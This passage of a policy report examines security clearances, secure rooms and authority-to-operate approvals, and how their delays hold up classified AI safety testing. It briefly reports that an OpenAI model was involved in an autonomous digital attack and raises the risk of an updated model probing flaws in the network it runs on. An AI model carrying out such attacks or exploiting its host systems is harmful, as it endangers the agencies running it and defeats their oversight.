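One company said that a provider of rented secure space demanded a nonrefundable fee to reserve a room for a contract that the company might not win. MITRE couldn't verify this account, but it recommended banning such fees before they became normal practice. It also warned that providers could effectively pick the winners of contracts by giving scarce space to the highest bidder. Some of the security firms that MITRE consulted sell access to classified facilities, so some of the support for renting space may have come from companies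 that would profit from it. A rented room is also of little use if each new agency insists on inspecting it again, so MITRE considers reciprocity between agencies a precondition for this market.

The department has meanwhile chosen to add rooms. Its mobile SCIFs would go to military bases, business advice centers and other places where companies need them, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*, reports that the department may build more than the first 50. They could ease the uneven distribution of space faster than permanent construction would. A mobile unit seems well suited to reading documents and holding meetings. It is less clear whether it could power and cool a server for a frontier model, though a unit connected to a classified data center wouldn't have to.

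Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) write in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* that it is also unclear who would pay for using mobile secure rooms. A more basic limit, they point out, is that a company still needs its own entity clearance before its staff can do classified work in one of these rooms, even if the government owns the room and parks it outside the company's office.

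## Security clearances for people and organizations

An AI researcher can apply for a US security clearance only through a sponsor, either a federal agency or an employer with an entity clearance. The sponsor has to show that the researcher's job requires access to classified information.

### From sponsorship to access

The researcher first fills out a questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that this typically takes 3 to 10 days, plus 2 to 5 more if the applicant has to correct mistakes. Investigators then check records and interview relatives, friends, neighbors and employers. DCSA, which also oversees contractors, conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations. Finally, an adjudicator weighs the results and decides whether the government can trust the applicant.

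A favorable decision makes the researcher eligible for classified information up to a certain level, but it doesn't grant access to any. To get access, the researcher also needs a place on the project and a specific reason to see the information, called a "need-to-know". MITRE found that small companies new to classified work often miss this distinction when they assign staff.

Compartments have their own admission process. After an additional review, a security officer briefs the new member, who signs a nondisclosure agreement. Since July 2023, the government has been able to delegate this briefing to contractors' own security officers, but contractors told MITRE that government officers were often unwilling to delegate it. The Department of Defense also limits how many technical staff a contractor can bring into a special access program, and how many supporting staff, such as IT managers,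 it can bring into programs that use sensitive compartmented information. Some companies admit and remove people as often as every week to stay within the limits.

An interim clearance lets someone start work after a first review of their paperwork, while the full investigation continues. LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization) interviewed experts for a report on bringing outside specialists into government during an AI crisis. The experts said that an interim clearance can save several months, but that some agencies limit holders' work so heavily that the clearance is of little use.

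The Department of Energy grants its own clearances for nuclear information. Its Q clearance covers the most sensitive Restricted Data, including weapon designs, and its L clearance covers less sensitive material. GAO reports that under current reforms, investigators will use the same tier of background check for a Q clearance as for Top Secret, and the same tier for L as for Secret. Someone with a Top Secret clearance from another department may therefore already have passed an investigation at the required tier, but the Department of Energy still has to accept the result and agree that the person needs the nuclear information.

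Agencies are supposed to accept each other's investigations and decisions, but MITRE heard of some transfers that took a few days and others that took more than a year for people with current clearances. Some agencies require another polygraph. Others require a separate judgment of whether someone's conduct suits the particular job, which the Department of Defense doesn't usually make. In some cases, a person could start almost immediately under one type of contract but had to wait months to do essentially the same work under another, a difference that the vetting standard can't explain.

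### What the official waiting times leave out

A first Top Secret clearance took an average of 206 days in early 2025, compared with a goal of 114 days, according to *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026). Average times lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to fiscal year 2025. LawAI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information takes at least six months and often a year or more.

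The official average covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases. If the slowest tenth took 500 days on average, for example, the average for everyone would be about 235 days. Experts with many foreign contacts or a complicated history of living abroad are more likely than most applicants to be in that tenth.

The underlying data are also unreliable. GAO checked 305 statistics that seven agencies had supplied to ODNI for one quarter of 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 that measured waiting times, 36 were inaccurate. These findings can't be generalized to the whole government, but the seven agencies included DCSA, whose calculation error affected 95 percent of all completed clearances.

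The error arose because DCSA dropped the slowest cases within each phase, which made every phase look faster than it was. It should have dropped only the slowest tenth of cases overall and used the remaining cases to measure every phase. At one agency, the first phase appeared to take 28 days when the correct average was 36. DCSA used this method from fiscal year 2020 and corrected it at the start of fiscal year 2025.

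Some of the increase in waiting times up to 2025 may therefore come from the correction. But the correction can't easily explain increases between 2022 and 2024, when DCSA used the same faulty method throughout, so the process probably did get slower, though how much slower is much less certain.

The 206-day figure dates from after the correction, which makes it more trustworthy than earlier averages. But half of the 12 waiting-time statistics unaffected by DCSA's error were also wrong, though by less than 20 percent. An error of up to that size in the national figure would put the true average between about 170 and 250 days. The official count also left out the time before the applicant submitted the questionnaire and the time spent correcting mistakes, which together could add as many as 15 days. GAO recommended that ODNI check agencies' data properly, and *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel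 Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that GAO was still pressing ODNI to act on its vetting recommendations in July 2026.

A project manager can use the average clearance time to plan a budget but can't rely on it to promise a start date, because one essential expert whose case takes 400 days can delay a test even if everyone else is cleared in 150.

### The computer system that was due in 2019

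Part of the delay comes from old technology. In 2015, intruders compromised vetting files on more than 22 million federal employees and contractors. The next year, the Department of Defense began building a replacement system, the National Background Investigation Services, which it expected to finish in 2019.

DCSA took over the project in 2020 and promised the system's main functions by the end of fiscal year 2023. It missed that date too and paused development in early 2024. The department then decided to modernize the old systems instead of building everything new. Czyz puts spending through fiscal year 2024 at $2.4 billion and expects another $2.2 billion through fiscal year 2031. Both figures include the cost of keeping vetting systems running, so the $4.6 billion total overstates the cost of the new software.

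The department now plans to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027. GAO considers its latest cost estimate reliable but not its schedule, because DCSA hasn't identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late or calculated the risk of delay. At least 46 percent of the related milestones slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

Officials want the finished system to approve low-risk cases automatically so adjudicators can concentrate on difficult ones. It should also help with continuous vetting, the automated checks for problems after someone has a clearance. People have to review the alerts from these checks, which rose from about 30,000 per quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025.

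DCSA is also using AI for background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described having AI make "little tiny decisions" and passing the results to a human. Applicants shouldn't expect a clearance within hours, because faster record checks don't shorten the wait for a sponsor, a final decision or a place in a compartment.

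### Clearing an organization

An organization also needs a sponsor, which can be a government agency or a contractor that already has an entity clearance. The sponsor usually proves the need for classified access with a form that sets out a contract's security requirements. The government could issue this form when it invites bids, but companies told MITRE that it rarely does so before awarding the contract. A newcomer therefore can't easily get the clearance it needs to compete for a contract without already having a contract.

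Sponsorship by a large contractor offers a way around this but gives the contractor a lot of power over the newcomer. Smaller companies complained to MITRE of lower profits and having to reveal proprietary information. Of the academic institutions that answered MITRE's questionnaire, 60 percent preferred the government as their main or only sponsor. Independent evaluators have another reason to prefer government sponsorship, since a contractor that sells AI to the government could have an interest in the results of their evaluations.

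The organization then submits its ownership and management details to DCSA. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who oversees its insider threat program need personnel clearances. A nonprofit with a foreign director may therefore have to change its leadership or set up a separate American organization.

Companies and the government both cause delays. Government officials told MITRE that more than half of first submissions contained errors or lacked information. Companies replied that DCSA pointed out mistakes a few at a time, so they would fix one set and then learn of another. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is paying two companies to develop software that guides applicants through the forms, much as tax software does. The software could prevent many mistakes, but companies would still need to find a sponsor.

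An organization that already has an entity clearance can still wait months to extend it to a new site. One large contractor waited about seven months on average, and individual cases took between 1 and 17 months. Much of the paperwork repeated information that DCSA had already approved.

The misleading official name, "facility clearance", also causes problems. MITRE describes a company that had a valid entity clearance through an intelligence agency. When a military department asked for its facility clearance, the company didn't realize the two were the same and repeated the whole process.

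Keeping a clearance can be difficult for an organization that does classified work only occasionally. Government training material recommends ending an entity clearance after 12 months without classified work or attempts to win any. An AI evaluator might help with one classified test and then spend more than a year on public research. MITRE proposes extending the limit to five years if the organization proves each year that it is still seeking classified work. That seems reasonable, because the organization would still have to report changes in its ownership and management.

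### Foreign owners and investors

Every organization that seeks an entity clearance must also disclose its foreign ties, so that the government can judge whether a foreign owner, investor or customer could influence it. Companies told MITRE that the current form takes 138 hours on average, with estimates ranging from 3 to 300 hours. The review took an average of 40 weeks from submission to final approval. Three interviewees said it had taken about two years, and that DCSA hadn't asked their companies for more information until after the first year.

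The whole entity clearance process can take up to three years for a foreign-owned company entering the system for the first time. A company with no foreign ties may get through faster. MITRE got its evidence on foreign ownership from only 21 companies and individuals, most of whom dealt with foreign-owned businesses.

A company with a foreign owner can still get an entity clearance, but DCSA can require outside directors, limits on shared staff and services, and monitoring of email from the foreign parent. About 3 percent of the roughly 10,000 organizations with entity clearances work under such arrangements. While they wait for a final agreement, companies often have to follow stricter temporary rules. One company could not work with its parent to obtain commercial technology, which delayed its product by more than a year.

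AI startups are likely to find this review especially difficult because many raise money from venture capital funds, whose own investors may be foreign. MITRE reports that companies struggled to get the necessary details from these funds and that some DCSA staff lacked training in venture investment. A nonprofit evaluator with foreign donors or board members would probably face similar questions, even if it has no owners.

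### Why the rules hit AI research hard

Only US citizens, including naturalized immigrants, can get a full security clearance. Permanent residents can't, even though the June export directive didn't count them as foreign. According to LawAI, many of the leading AI specialists in the United States are immigrants, and a significant portion of the country's AI experts are not citizens.

Restrictions on individuals affect teams even more. Suppose clearance requires citizenship, and 40 percent of the qualified people in some area of AI safety are non-citizens. The chance that a team of five chosen at random from these qualified people are all citizens is 0.6^5, or about 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of cases, the team has to work without at least one member or find a replacement who may not know the model or the test as well.

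The government can occasionally give a non-citizen a limited access authorization for specific information up to the Secret level. The authorization does not cover Top Secret, intelligence or nuclear weapons information, so it would not help with the most sensitive tests.

Britain's clearance system relies less on citizenship than America's. Its Security Check allows regular access to SECRET material and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Developed Vetting, which includes a long personal interview and a closer look at finances, allows frequent unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. A lower level, the Counter-Terrorist Check, is mainly for people who work near sensitive sites or public figures. Applicants for the two higher levels don't generally have to be British, although departments reserve some posts for British nationals. Applicants must usually have lived in the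 country for several years, so that officials can check their history. A British testing body can therefore clear some foreign researchers whom an American one would have to exclude.

American rules on drug use exclude or discourage other candidates. Most US states now allow some marijuana use. LawAI's experts said that some federal agencies overlook use from several years ago, while others tolerate almost none. A candidate can't easily predict the result, and someone with a good job at an AI company has little reason to spend months finding out.

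There is some evidence of the effect on government hiring. In September, CISA was trying to rebuild its workforce after the previous year's cuts, and its chief said roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026). Not all of them will necessarily give up waiting, and nobody has published a count of the AI specialists who have. MITRE also heard that some people with clearances had moved to jobs that didn't require one because they were tired of sitting idle between projects.

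### The case for careful vetting

Locks and shielding can keep strangers out of a SCIF, but they do little to stop someone who works there from leaking information. An evaluator testing a model for nuclear weapons knowledge may see both classified weapon information and the methods that get the model to reveal it. If the evaluator passes that information to a foreign government, nobody can undo the leak. A project can usually recover from a delay of a few months, so a government may reasonably accept many delays to prevent one such leak.

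The contractors who complained to MITRE mostly accepted this argument. Companies with foreign owners agreed that foreign influence was a real risk. MITRE recommended making the review more efficient without reducing its requirements.

A long wait for a clearance isn't evidence of careful vetting, because an application gets no scrutiny while it sits unread, and a second agency that repeats the same check may learn nothing new. GAO placed the clearance process on its list of high-risk programs in 2018, partly because the government lacked measures of the quality of investigations. Without such measures, neither officials nor critics can show whether slower investigations catch more spies. Cutting idle time and repeated checks is therefore a safer way to save time than shortening the investigation itself.

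### Getting experts in faster

LawAI concludes that most of the people the government would need in an AI crisis work outside it, and that even the government's expedited hiring methods usually take three to six months. Each method also has a limitation. One lets the government borrow staff and share the cost with their employer, but not if the employer is a for-profit company, which rules out OpenAI and Anthropic. Another lets it bring in experts and consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do. A third allows broader work but doesn't let the government share the cost of a specialist's salary.

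The Department of Defense's Enhanced Security Program gives experts a faster route into classified discussions when neither they nor their employers have a clearance, but only up to the Secret level. None of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of it. MITRE wants to extend it to Top Secret, although an interim clearance at that level would still take about 180 days. The program could help officials consult an AI researcher about a problem they expect to last for months, but it would be too slow for an attack already in progress.

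Contracts can be quicker if agencies prepare them in advance. LawAI's experts estimated that an agency with a suitable contract in place could order work within weeks, or one or two months at most. Choosing a new contractor under the ordinary rules can take up to two years. The conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, which can be a serious obstacle for someone who owns shares in an AI company, generally don't apply to contract staff. Contract staff still need clearances, so an agency would have to start the clearance process before the crisis too.

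LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would get clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs, train together and join the government for short periods when needed. Their pay and job protection would be similar to those of military reservists.

The cost of vetting them would be modest. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000 at the lowest rate, so clearing 300 people would cost at least $1.5 million, not counting pay, training and administration. This looks like good value, because the government would do the slow vetting before anyone needed the clearances.

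A reserve would still have weaknesses. An AI company might refuse to release its best engineers in a crisis that also threatened its systems. Members who worked for a developer would have a conflict of interest if the crisis involved its model or a competitor's. Members' clearances could lapse if they went too long without classified access, so the government would have to keep them formally attached and under continuous vetting. It would also have to arrange access in advance to the compartments they would probably need.

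The corps would not solve the citizenship problem either. The government could partly make up for this by having non-citizens do unclassified work, such as building test software and studying open-weight models, while cleared members applied the results to classified material. This would work best if both groups had practiced together, because the cleared members couldn't describe a classified failure to the people who wrote the software.

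## Approval to run a model on government computers

Even a cleared team in an accredited room can't run a model until a government official, called the authorizing official, signs an authority to operate (ATO) for the computer system it runs on. Contractors may carry out the security checks, but only the authorizing official can accept the risk.

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of the approval process. Carroll, a Space Force major, wrote it at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), using government documents, audits and the accounts of people who have sought or granted these approvals.

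### What the approval covers

An ATO is separate from other kinds of approval that people often confuse with it. SCIF accreditation covers the room but not the computers in it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses each commercial cloud service for unclassified government work once and shares the results so that hundreds of agencies can reuse them. An agency that builds its own system on an approved cloud service still needs an ATO for that system, which Carroll says many program managers and contractors don't realize.

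Neither an ATO nor a FedRAMP authorization measures what a model can do or how it behaves. By August 4, 2026, federal agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) notes that one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. A service can protect its customers' data well while the model inside it does something dangerous, so checking for dangerous behavior takes a separate evaluation.

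The Department of Defense also sorts cloud systems by impact level. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, with level 5 for national security systems. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, and level 7 covers more restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). One service may need several approvals. Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models got a FedRAMP authorization in August 2024 and approval for Top Secret work in January 2025. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) reports that the level 6 approval followed in February 2025. The service could therefore handle Top Secret material before the department had approved it for Secret.

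### The Risk Management Framework

Agencies follow a procedure from NIST called the Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps, numbered 0 to 6:

- **Step 0, prepare:** The organization sets its own rules, forms and tolerance for risk.
- **Step 1, categorize:** The team that wants the system decides how sensitive its information will be.
- **Step 2, select:** The team chooses security requirements, called controls, from a catalog of more than 1,000. Several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems.
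- **Step 3, implement:** The team puts the controls in place and collects evidence, such as scan results and access policies.
- **Step 4, assess:** An assessor checks the evidence and sometimes the system itself.
- **Step 5, authorize:** The authorizing official accepts or rejects the remaining risk. An approval can last up to three years.
- **Step 6, monitor:** The team tracks changes and reports problems for as long as the system runs.

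Several of these steps are hard to apply to AI models. In step 1, the team has to predict what information the system will hold, but a more capable model may produce more sensitive answers than the one it replaces. In step 4, few assessors know enough about AI to judge a model's training data or how it reaches decisions. Carroll reports that some assessors still ask for documents about physical hardware when the system runs in a cloud. Developers also can't produce some of the standard evidence, because it doesn't apply to AI models.

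Updates cause the most trouble. Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, described an ATO as "a snapshot in time" of software that keeps changing. A significant change may require a new review, but the rules don't define "significant" precisely. When a developer installs a new version of a model, the servers, user accounts and firewalls may stay the same, so reviewing the whole system again would mostly repeat old checks. But if the team calls the update minor, nobody may examine the new model, which could be much better at finding flaws in the network it runs on, for example.

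### One drone program, several approvals

An authorization to operate (ATO) covers the people, procedures and technology used for a specific mission. A chatbot that drafts training schedules on one base poses less risk than the same chatbot summarizing raw intelligence for a combat unit. That difference is a good reason to review the software when it moves to a new mission, but not to repeat every check.

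Carroll describes a hypothetical program manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that brings commercial technology into the military. The manager wants to supply AI-enabled drones to Air Force, Army and Navy units. To do so, the manager must first find an authorizing official with power over at least one of these missions, but there is no directory of these officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each responsible for an area such as aircraft, finance or logistics, and an official may have a backlog of over a year. After months of asking around, the manager finds an Air Force official willing to take the case.

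The manager then spends weeks or months getting passwords for the websites that hold the official's requirements. The contractor needs a separate authorization to operate (ATO) for the unclassified copy of the system, where it develops updates. The official requires several hundred controls before approving anything, for fear that the program will stop improving security once it has its ATO. An assessor who doesn't know AI takes about a month to review the system. The file sits in a queue for months more, is returned because a document is missing, and goes back in the queue. The ATO, when granted, lasts only a year because the program has no guaranteed funding beyond that.

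The Army's official then reviews the Air Force file, disagrees with the assessment and refuses to approve the drones. The manager could appeal but builds a new file instead, because Army units need the drones. The drones also use sensitive compartmented information, so the intelligence agencies require their own ATO, with different controls and forms.

The story is invented and combines many possible problems in one case, so it doesn't show what usually happens, but it does illustrate why reciprocity fails even when everyone acts reasonably. An authorizing official may be blamed for a breach but isn't held accountable for a delay. If the official accepts a colleague's work, the program manager saves a lot of time, while the official takes on a risk and gains very little.

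### Nobody knows how long approval takes

Carroll searched public and internal government records for baseline data on approval times and found none, either for the whole process or for any single step. People also measure approval time from different starting points. Program managers count from when the contract is awarded, authorizing officials from when they receive a complete file, and contractors from when they learn what the official wants. Their figures for the same project could all be accurate and still differ by a year or more.

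A cybersecurity firm that performs these assessments found that 20 of its projects took up to 36 months. The firm's clients may not be typical, and the maximum is a poor guide to the usual wait. Companies that advertise an "ATO in a day" generally mean an update to a system that already has approval, or an application on a platform that does. Such a platform can satisfy more than 80 percent of the required controls. If an application needs 300 controls, its team may have to handle fewer than 60, while a newcomer with its own hardware has to handle all 300.

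Carroll concludes that first-time applicants lose most of their time in the early stages, when they have to find an official and learn the requirements. Carroll's evidence is practitioners' recollections, but the conclusion seems plausible because those stages depend on personal contacts that newcomers don't have.

### From public release to classified use

The dates when models reached classified networks are easier to establish. The table covers three OpenAI models that Microsoft made available on isolated government clouds.

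| Model | Public release | Classified availability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Installed in the top secret cloud in May 2024; approved for wider use in January 2025 | 14 months to installation, 22 to approval |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Approved for top secret use in January 2025 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | Available in the secret and top secret clouds on January 15, 2026 | 35 days |

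DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reports that when Microsoft installed GPT-4, its chief technology officer for strategic missions wouldn't predict an approval date because "the government has a say". The government approved it eight months later, along with 25 other Microsoft products, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. Part of the 22-month gap was due to Microsoft's own preparation, since Gizmodo reported that the company had spent 18 months on the project before installation, including an overhaul of a supercomputer in Iowa.

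The wait for GPT-5.2, which Microsoft announced in *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026), was much shorter at 35 days, probably in large part because this earlier work had put the hardware in place and secured approvals for the service around the model. A developer without a classified cloud would probably take longer. Even after the model becomes available to Microsoft's customers, an agency needs separate ATOs for its own systems that use it.

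A small test can also move faster than a general service. NNSA's top secret tests of Claude 3 Sonnet began the month before Microsoft announced that it had installed GPT-4.

### The January strategy and the May agreements

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. His memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), makes meeting that deadline a main criterion for buying models. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and it calls for parts of the department to quickly accept one another's authorizations to operate (ATOs). Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department now treated obstacles such as ATOs as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University.

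The board can remove forms and internal rules, but it can't waive the information security law that ATOs are based on. The memo also doesn't bind intelligence agencies outside the department. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, by the lawyers Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026), suggests that the department may also favor speed when it writes the security standards for AI systems that a new law requires. Hegseth acknowledged the tradeoff, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

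In May, the Defense Department, also called the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on level 6 and level 7 networks. The department gave no dates and named no models, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies are meeting the 30-day goal on those networks.

On unclassified systems, at least one product took much longer. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, on February 9 (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, Kelley and Konkel reported a new target of early July (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). It went live 203 days after the announcement, on August 31, following months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). It had cleared level 5, as had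 a version of Grok that arrived the same day (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

Anthropic was missing from the May list because it had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department had declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered its products off national security systems. More than six months after that order, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, since any one developer can fall behind. A department with several approved models can switch sooner, but it must keep more approvals up to date.

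### What an older model costs safety work

A model that is a few months old may be good enough for everyday office work, with the advantage that the public has had time to find its flaws. The delay is more damaging for safety research. Microsoft announced on May 7, 2024, that GPT-4 was available in the top secret cloud, and OpenAI released GPT-4o to the public six days later. Anyone using the classified copy to study whether AI could help build a weapon would then have been studying the previous model.

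A clean result on an old model doesn't show that its successor is safe, and the developer may already have fixed any flaw the test finds. The gap also makes it harder to divide work between cleared and uncleared staff. If uncleared researchers build a test on the current public model, their cleared colleagues may get different results on the older classified one and not know whether the classified material or the model version caused the difference.

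The approved product may also have fewer features. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil has no API and the official couldn't build agents on it. The department had reported in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so experiences evidently differ. The lack of an API would rule out many evaluations. For example, typing one prompt a minute, it would take 500 hours to collect 30,000 samples to look for a rare output.

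### Faster approval and what it could let through

Slow approval itself harms security, because fixes must go through the same process as new features. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while critical software fixes were waiting for an ATO. This is one person's belief, not the finding of an investigation, but waiting for approval does delay fixes. An Amazon Web Services employee said that the process also delays bringing more secure designs to the company's classified clouds.

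Under continuous authorization, which an Air Force software unit pioneered in 2018, the official approves the process that builds and tests updates. Updates that pass the tests can go live without a new ATO. This would suit AI models if the automatic tests covered the model's behavior. If they only scanned for known software flaws, a new model with dangerous new abilities could easily pass. An attacker who took over the update process could also send malicious code to every system that relies on it. Continuous authorization does little for newcomers, who still need a first ATO.

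Carroll also proposes automatic reciprocity. An ATO from any military or intelligence official would let every service use the system, except in listed cases such as nuclear command and control. The drone manager would then need one approval instead of three. But programs already shop around for lenient officials, and under this rule one mistaken approval would apply everywhere. If each official independently had a 5 percent chance of approving a certain insecure system, a program that tried five of them would have a 23 percent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.95^5). Carroll would guard against this with common minimum controls and AI "red teams" that continuously attack the system. Without those safeguards, automatic reciprocity looks like the riskiest of the reforms.

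The Army has started to automate the checks. Its Project Gatekeeper, which went live on October 23, 2026, lets vendors submit code and get results almost immediately, and the Army plans to add frontier models to help with the testing. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, quotes an official who said the idea was "not to lessen the security requirements". Early feedback should help vendors fix mistakes before they join a queue. But a code scan can't establish who will use the software, with what data or for what mission, which officials are supposed to judge before granting an ATO.

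AI testers can also miss things, and people may trust them too much. Carroll acknowledges both risks but argues that human assessors who fill in checklists for technology they don't understand already provide false assurance. She is more cautious about a proposed AI agent that would collect security assessments from across the government, because a spy who got into it would have a list of the government's weak points. She would try it first on low-risk unclassified systems.

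Congress has taken a different approach by making officials answer for delays. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires deadlines for ATO decisions, a way to appeal, written reasons for delays and regular reports to Congress. Officials under pressure might approve systems they would otherwise have questioned. But the reports could provide the first baseline data, which is needed to show whether any of these reforms saves time.

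The safest reform is to publish which officials approve systems for which missions and what they require. This would spare newcomers months of searching without lowering the standard for any system. For safety testing, an agency could also approve an isolated test system once and let evaluators replace the model in it without a new approval. A security failure in that system could still expose classified test material, but it wouldn't give an untested model control over military operations.

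## How the delays add up on a government project

The total delay on a project depends on how long each step takes and which steps have to wait for others. Approving a test system in advance could therefore save many months or none at all. If the team is still waiting for clearances when the system is ready, the system sits idle until the clearances come through.

Project managers calculate it by working forward from the first step:

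finish time of a step = its own duration + the latest finish time among the steps it waits for

A project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, known as the critical path. If a 10-month step and a 4-month step start together, both are done after 10 months, and cutting the shorter step to one month would not move that date.

### A worked example

This example follows a hypothetical small American company with no foreign owners, no cleared staff and no secure room. A government sponsor wants it to test a closed-weight model on classified questions about weapons. The durations below come from the evidence on each step, rounded to whole months, but applying them to this company is an assumption in every row, as is the order of the steps.

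| Step | Assumed time | Basis | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 2 months | Upper estimate by LawAI's experts for an agency with a suitable contract in place | Nothing |
| Entity clearance | 7 months | One large contractor's average for adding a site; a newcomer may wait longer | Contract |
| Staff clearances | 7 months | The 206-day average for a first Top Secret clearance | Entity clearance |
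| Secure room | 18 months | Middle of Cushman & Wakefield's range for building and accrediting a SCIF | Contract |
| Computer system | 8 months | The wait between GPT-4's installation in a top secret cloud and its approval | Secure room |
| Test | 1 month | The long end of the usual evaluation window | Staff clearances and computer system |

The example also assumes that the developer agrees at the start to put its weights on a server in the room, that building can begin before the entity clearance arrives, and that no official sends anything back. It uses SCIF and Top Secret figures in place of figures for the room and Q clearance that nuclear weapon designs would require, because nobody seems to have published waiting times for those. Eight months for the computer system may be too short, since some projects have taken up to 36. The totals are useful for comparing arrangements, but they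 are poor forecasts of how long a project would take.

The steps take 43 months if done one after another. If the company starts each step as early as it can, the two clearances, which take 14 months, overlap with the room and the computer, which take 26. The contract and the test add another three months, for a total of 29.

The staff would then have their clearances a year before the computer was ready. If the government met its goal of 114 days for a Top Secret clearance, they would have them three months sooner, but the test still couldn't start until the computer was ready.

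Sharing an existing room takes 10 weeks on average, according to companies that reported to MITRE. That shortens the room step by more than 15 months, but the total falls by only 12 months, to 17, because the clearances then become the longest sequence of steps. Faster clearances would now help, and meeting the 114-day goal would cut the total to 14 months. The sponsor could do slightly better by sponsoring the staff directly, so that their clearances didn't have to wait for the company's. That would cut the total from 17 months to 13.5 without speeding up any step.

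| Arrangement | Total time |
|---|---|
| Every step in sequence | 43 months |
| Steps in parallel, new room | 29 months |
| Steps in parallel, shared room | 17 months |
| Same, with clearances that meet the official goal | 14 months |
| People, room and system already in place | About 2 months |

The last row applies if the contract covers further tests and officials treat a new model as an update to the approved system. It includes 35 days to install the model, which is how long GPT-5.2 took to reach Microsoft's classified clouds, and four weeks to test it.

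A larger team would probably take longer than these totals suggest, because the official clearance average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. A team of five people picked at random has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including at least one person whose case falls in that tenth.

### Testing windows and release dates

Outside evaluators usually get one to four weeks with a model before its release. The new company needs 29 months, far longer than that window. Even the prepared team would miss it if it received the model four weeks before release, because installation alone takes five weeks. It would need an early version of the model, or a developer that had already put the model on a classified network.

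New models also keep arriving during the wait. Mythos 5.1 came 12 weeks after Mythos 5. At that pace, the new company would see about ten successors to the model its sponsor first had in mind, while the prepared team would finish three weeks before the next one arrived. Some releases are closer together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated June 30, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed 24 days later. The 12-week gap is a fairer measure because neither of these models was more capable than the best Anthropic already had, so an evaluator worried about new dangers could reasonably have skipped both.

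Most of the 29 months is a one-time delay. If the company kept its approvals, a second test would take about two months, and five tests in a row would take about 37 months in all. A sponsor that wants only one test would wait the full 29 months for it, and the company may lose its entity clearance if no more classified work follows within a year.

### The nuclear weapons tests

NNSA's work with Anthropic resembles the last row of the table. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. A later Anthropic post says the partnership began in April, the month testing started. The two sides most likely signed in February and took about two months to begin testing.

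NNSA could move that fast because it already had cleared weapons specialists and secure places for them to work. Anthropic also had a head start because, as Axios reports, it used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA began six months before the White House directed the Energy Department and other agencies, in October 2024, to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Two months may understate the preparation, because neither date shows when the talks started or how much work Anthropic and Amazon had done beforehand.

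The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Both models were already public, so NNSA had no release date to meet. The year of testing was the longest step, and quicker approvals would have saved at most a couple of months.

Secrecy also limited what Anthropic could learn from nuclear evaluations. The company ran none of its own and relied on NNSA, which gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. NNSA later supplied some example prompts that Anthropic could use, but the company apparently never saw the full set of questions and answers. Anthropic doesn't publish the results it receives.

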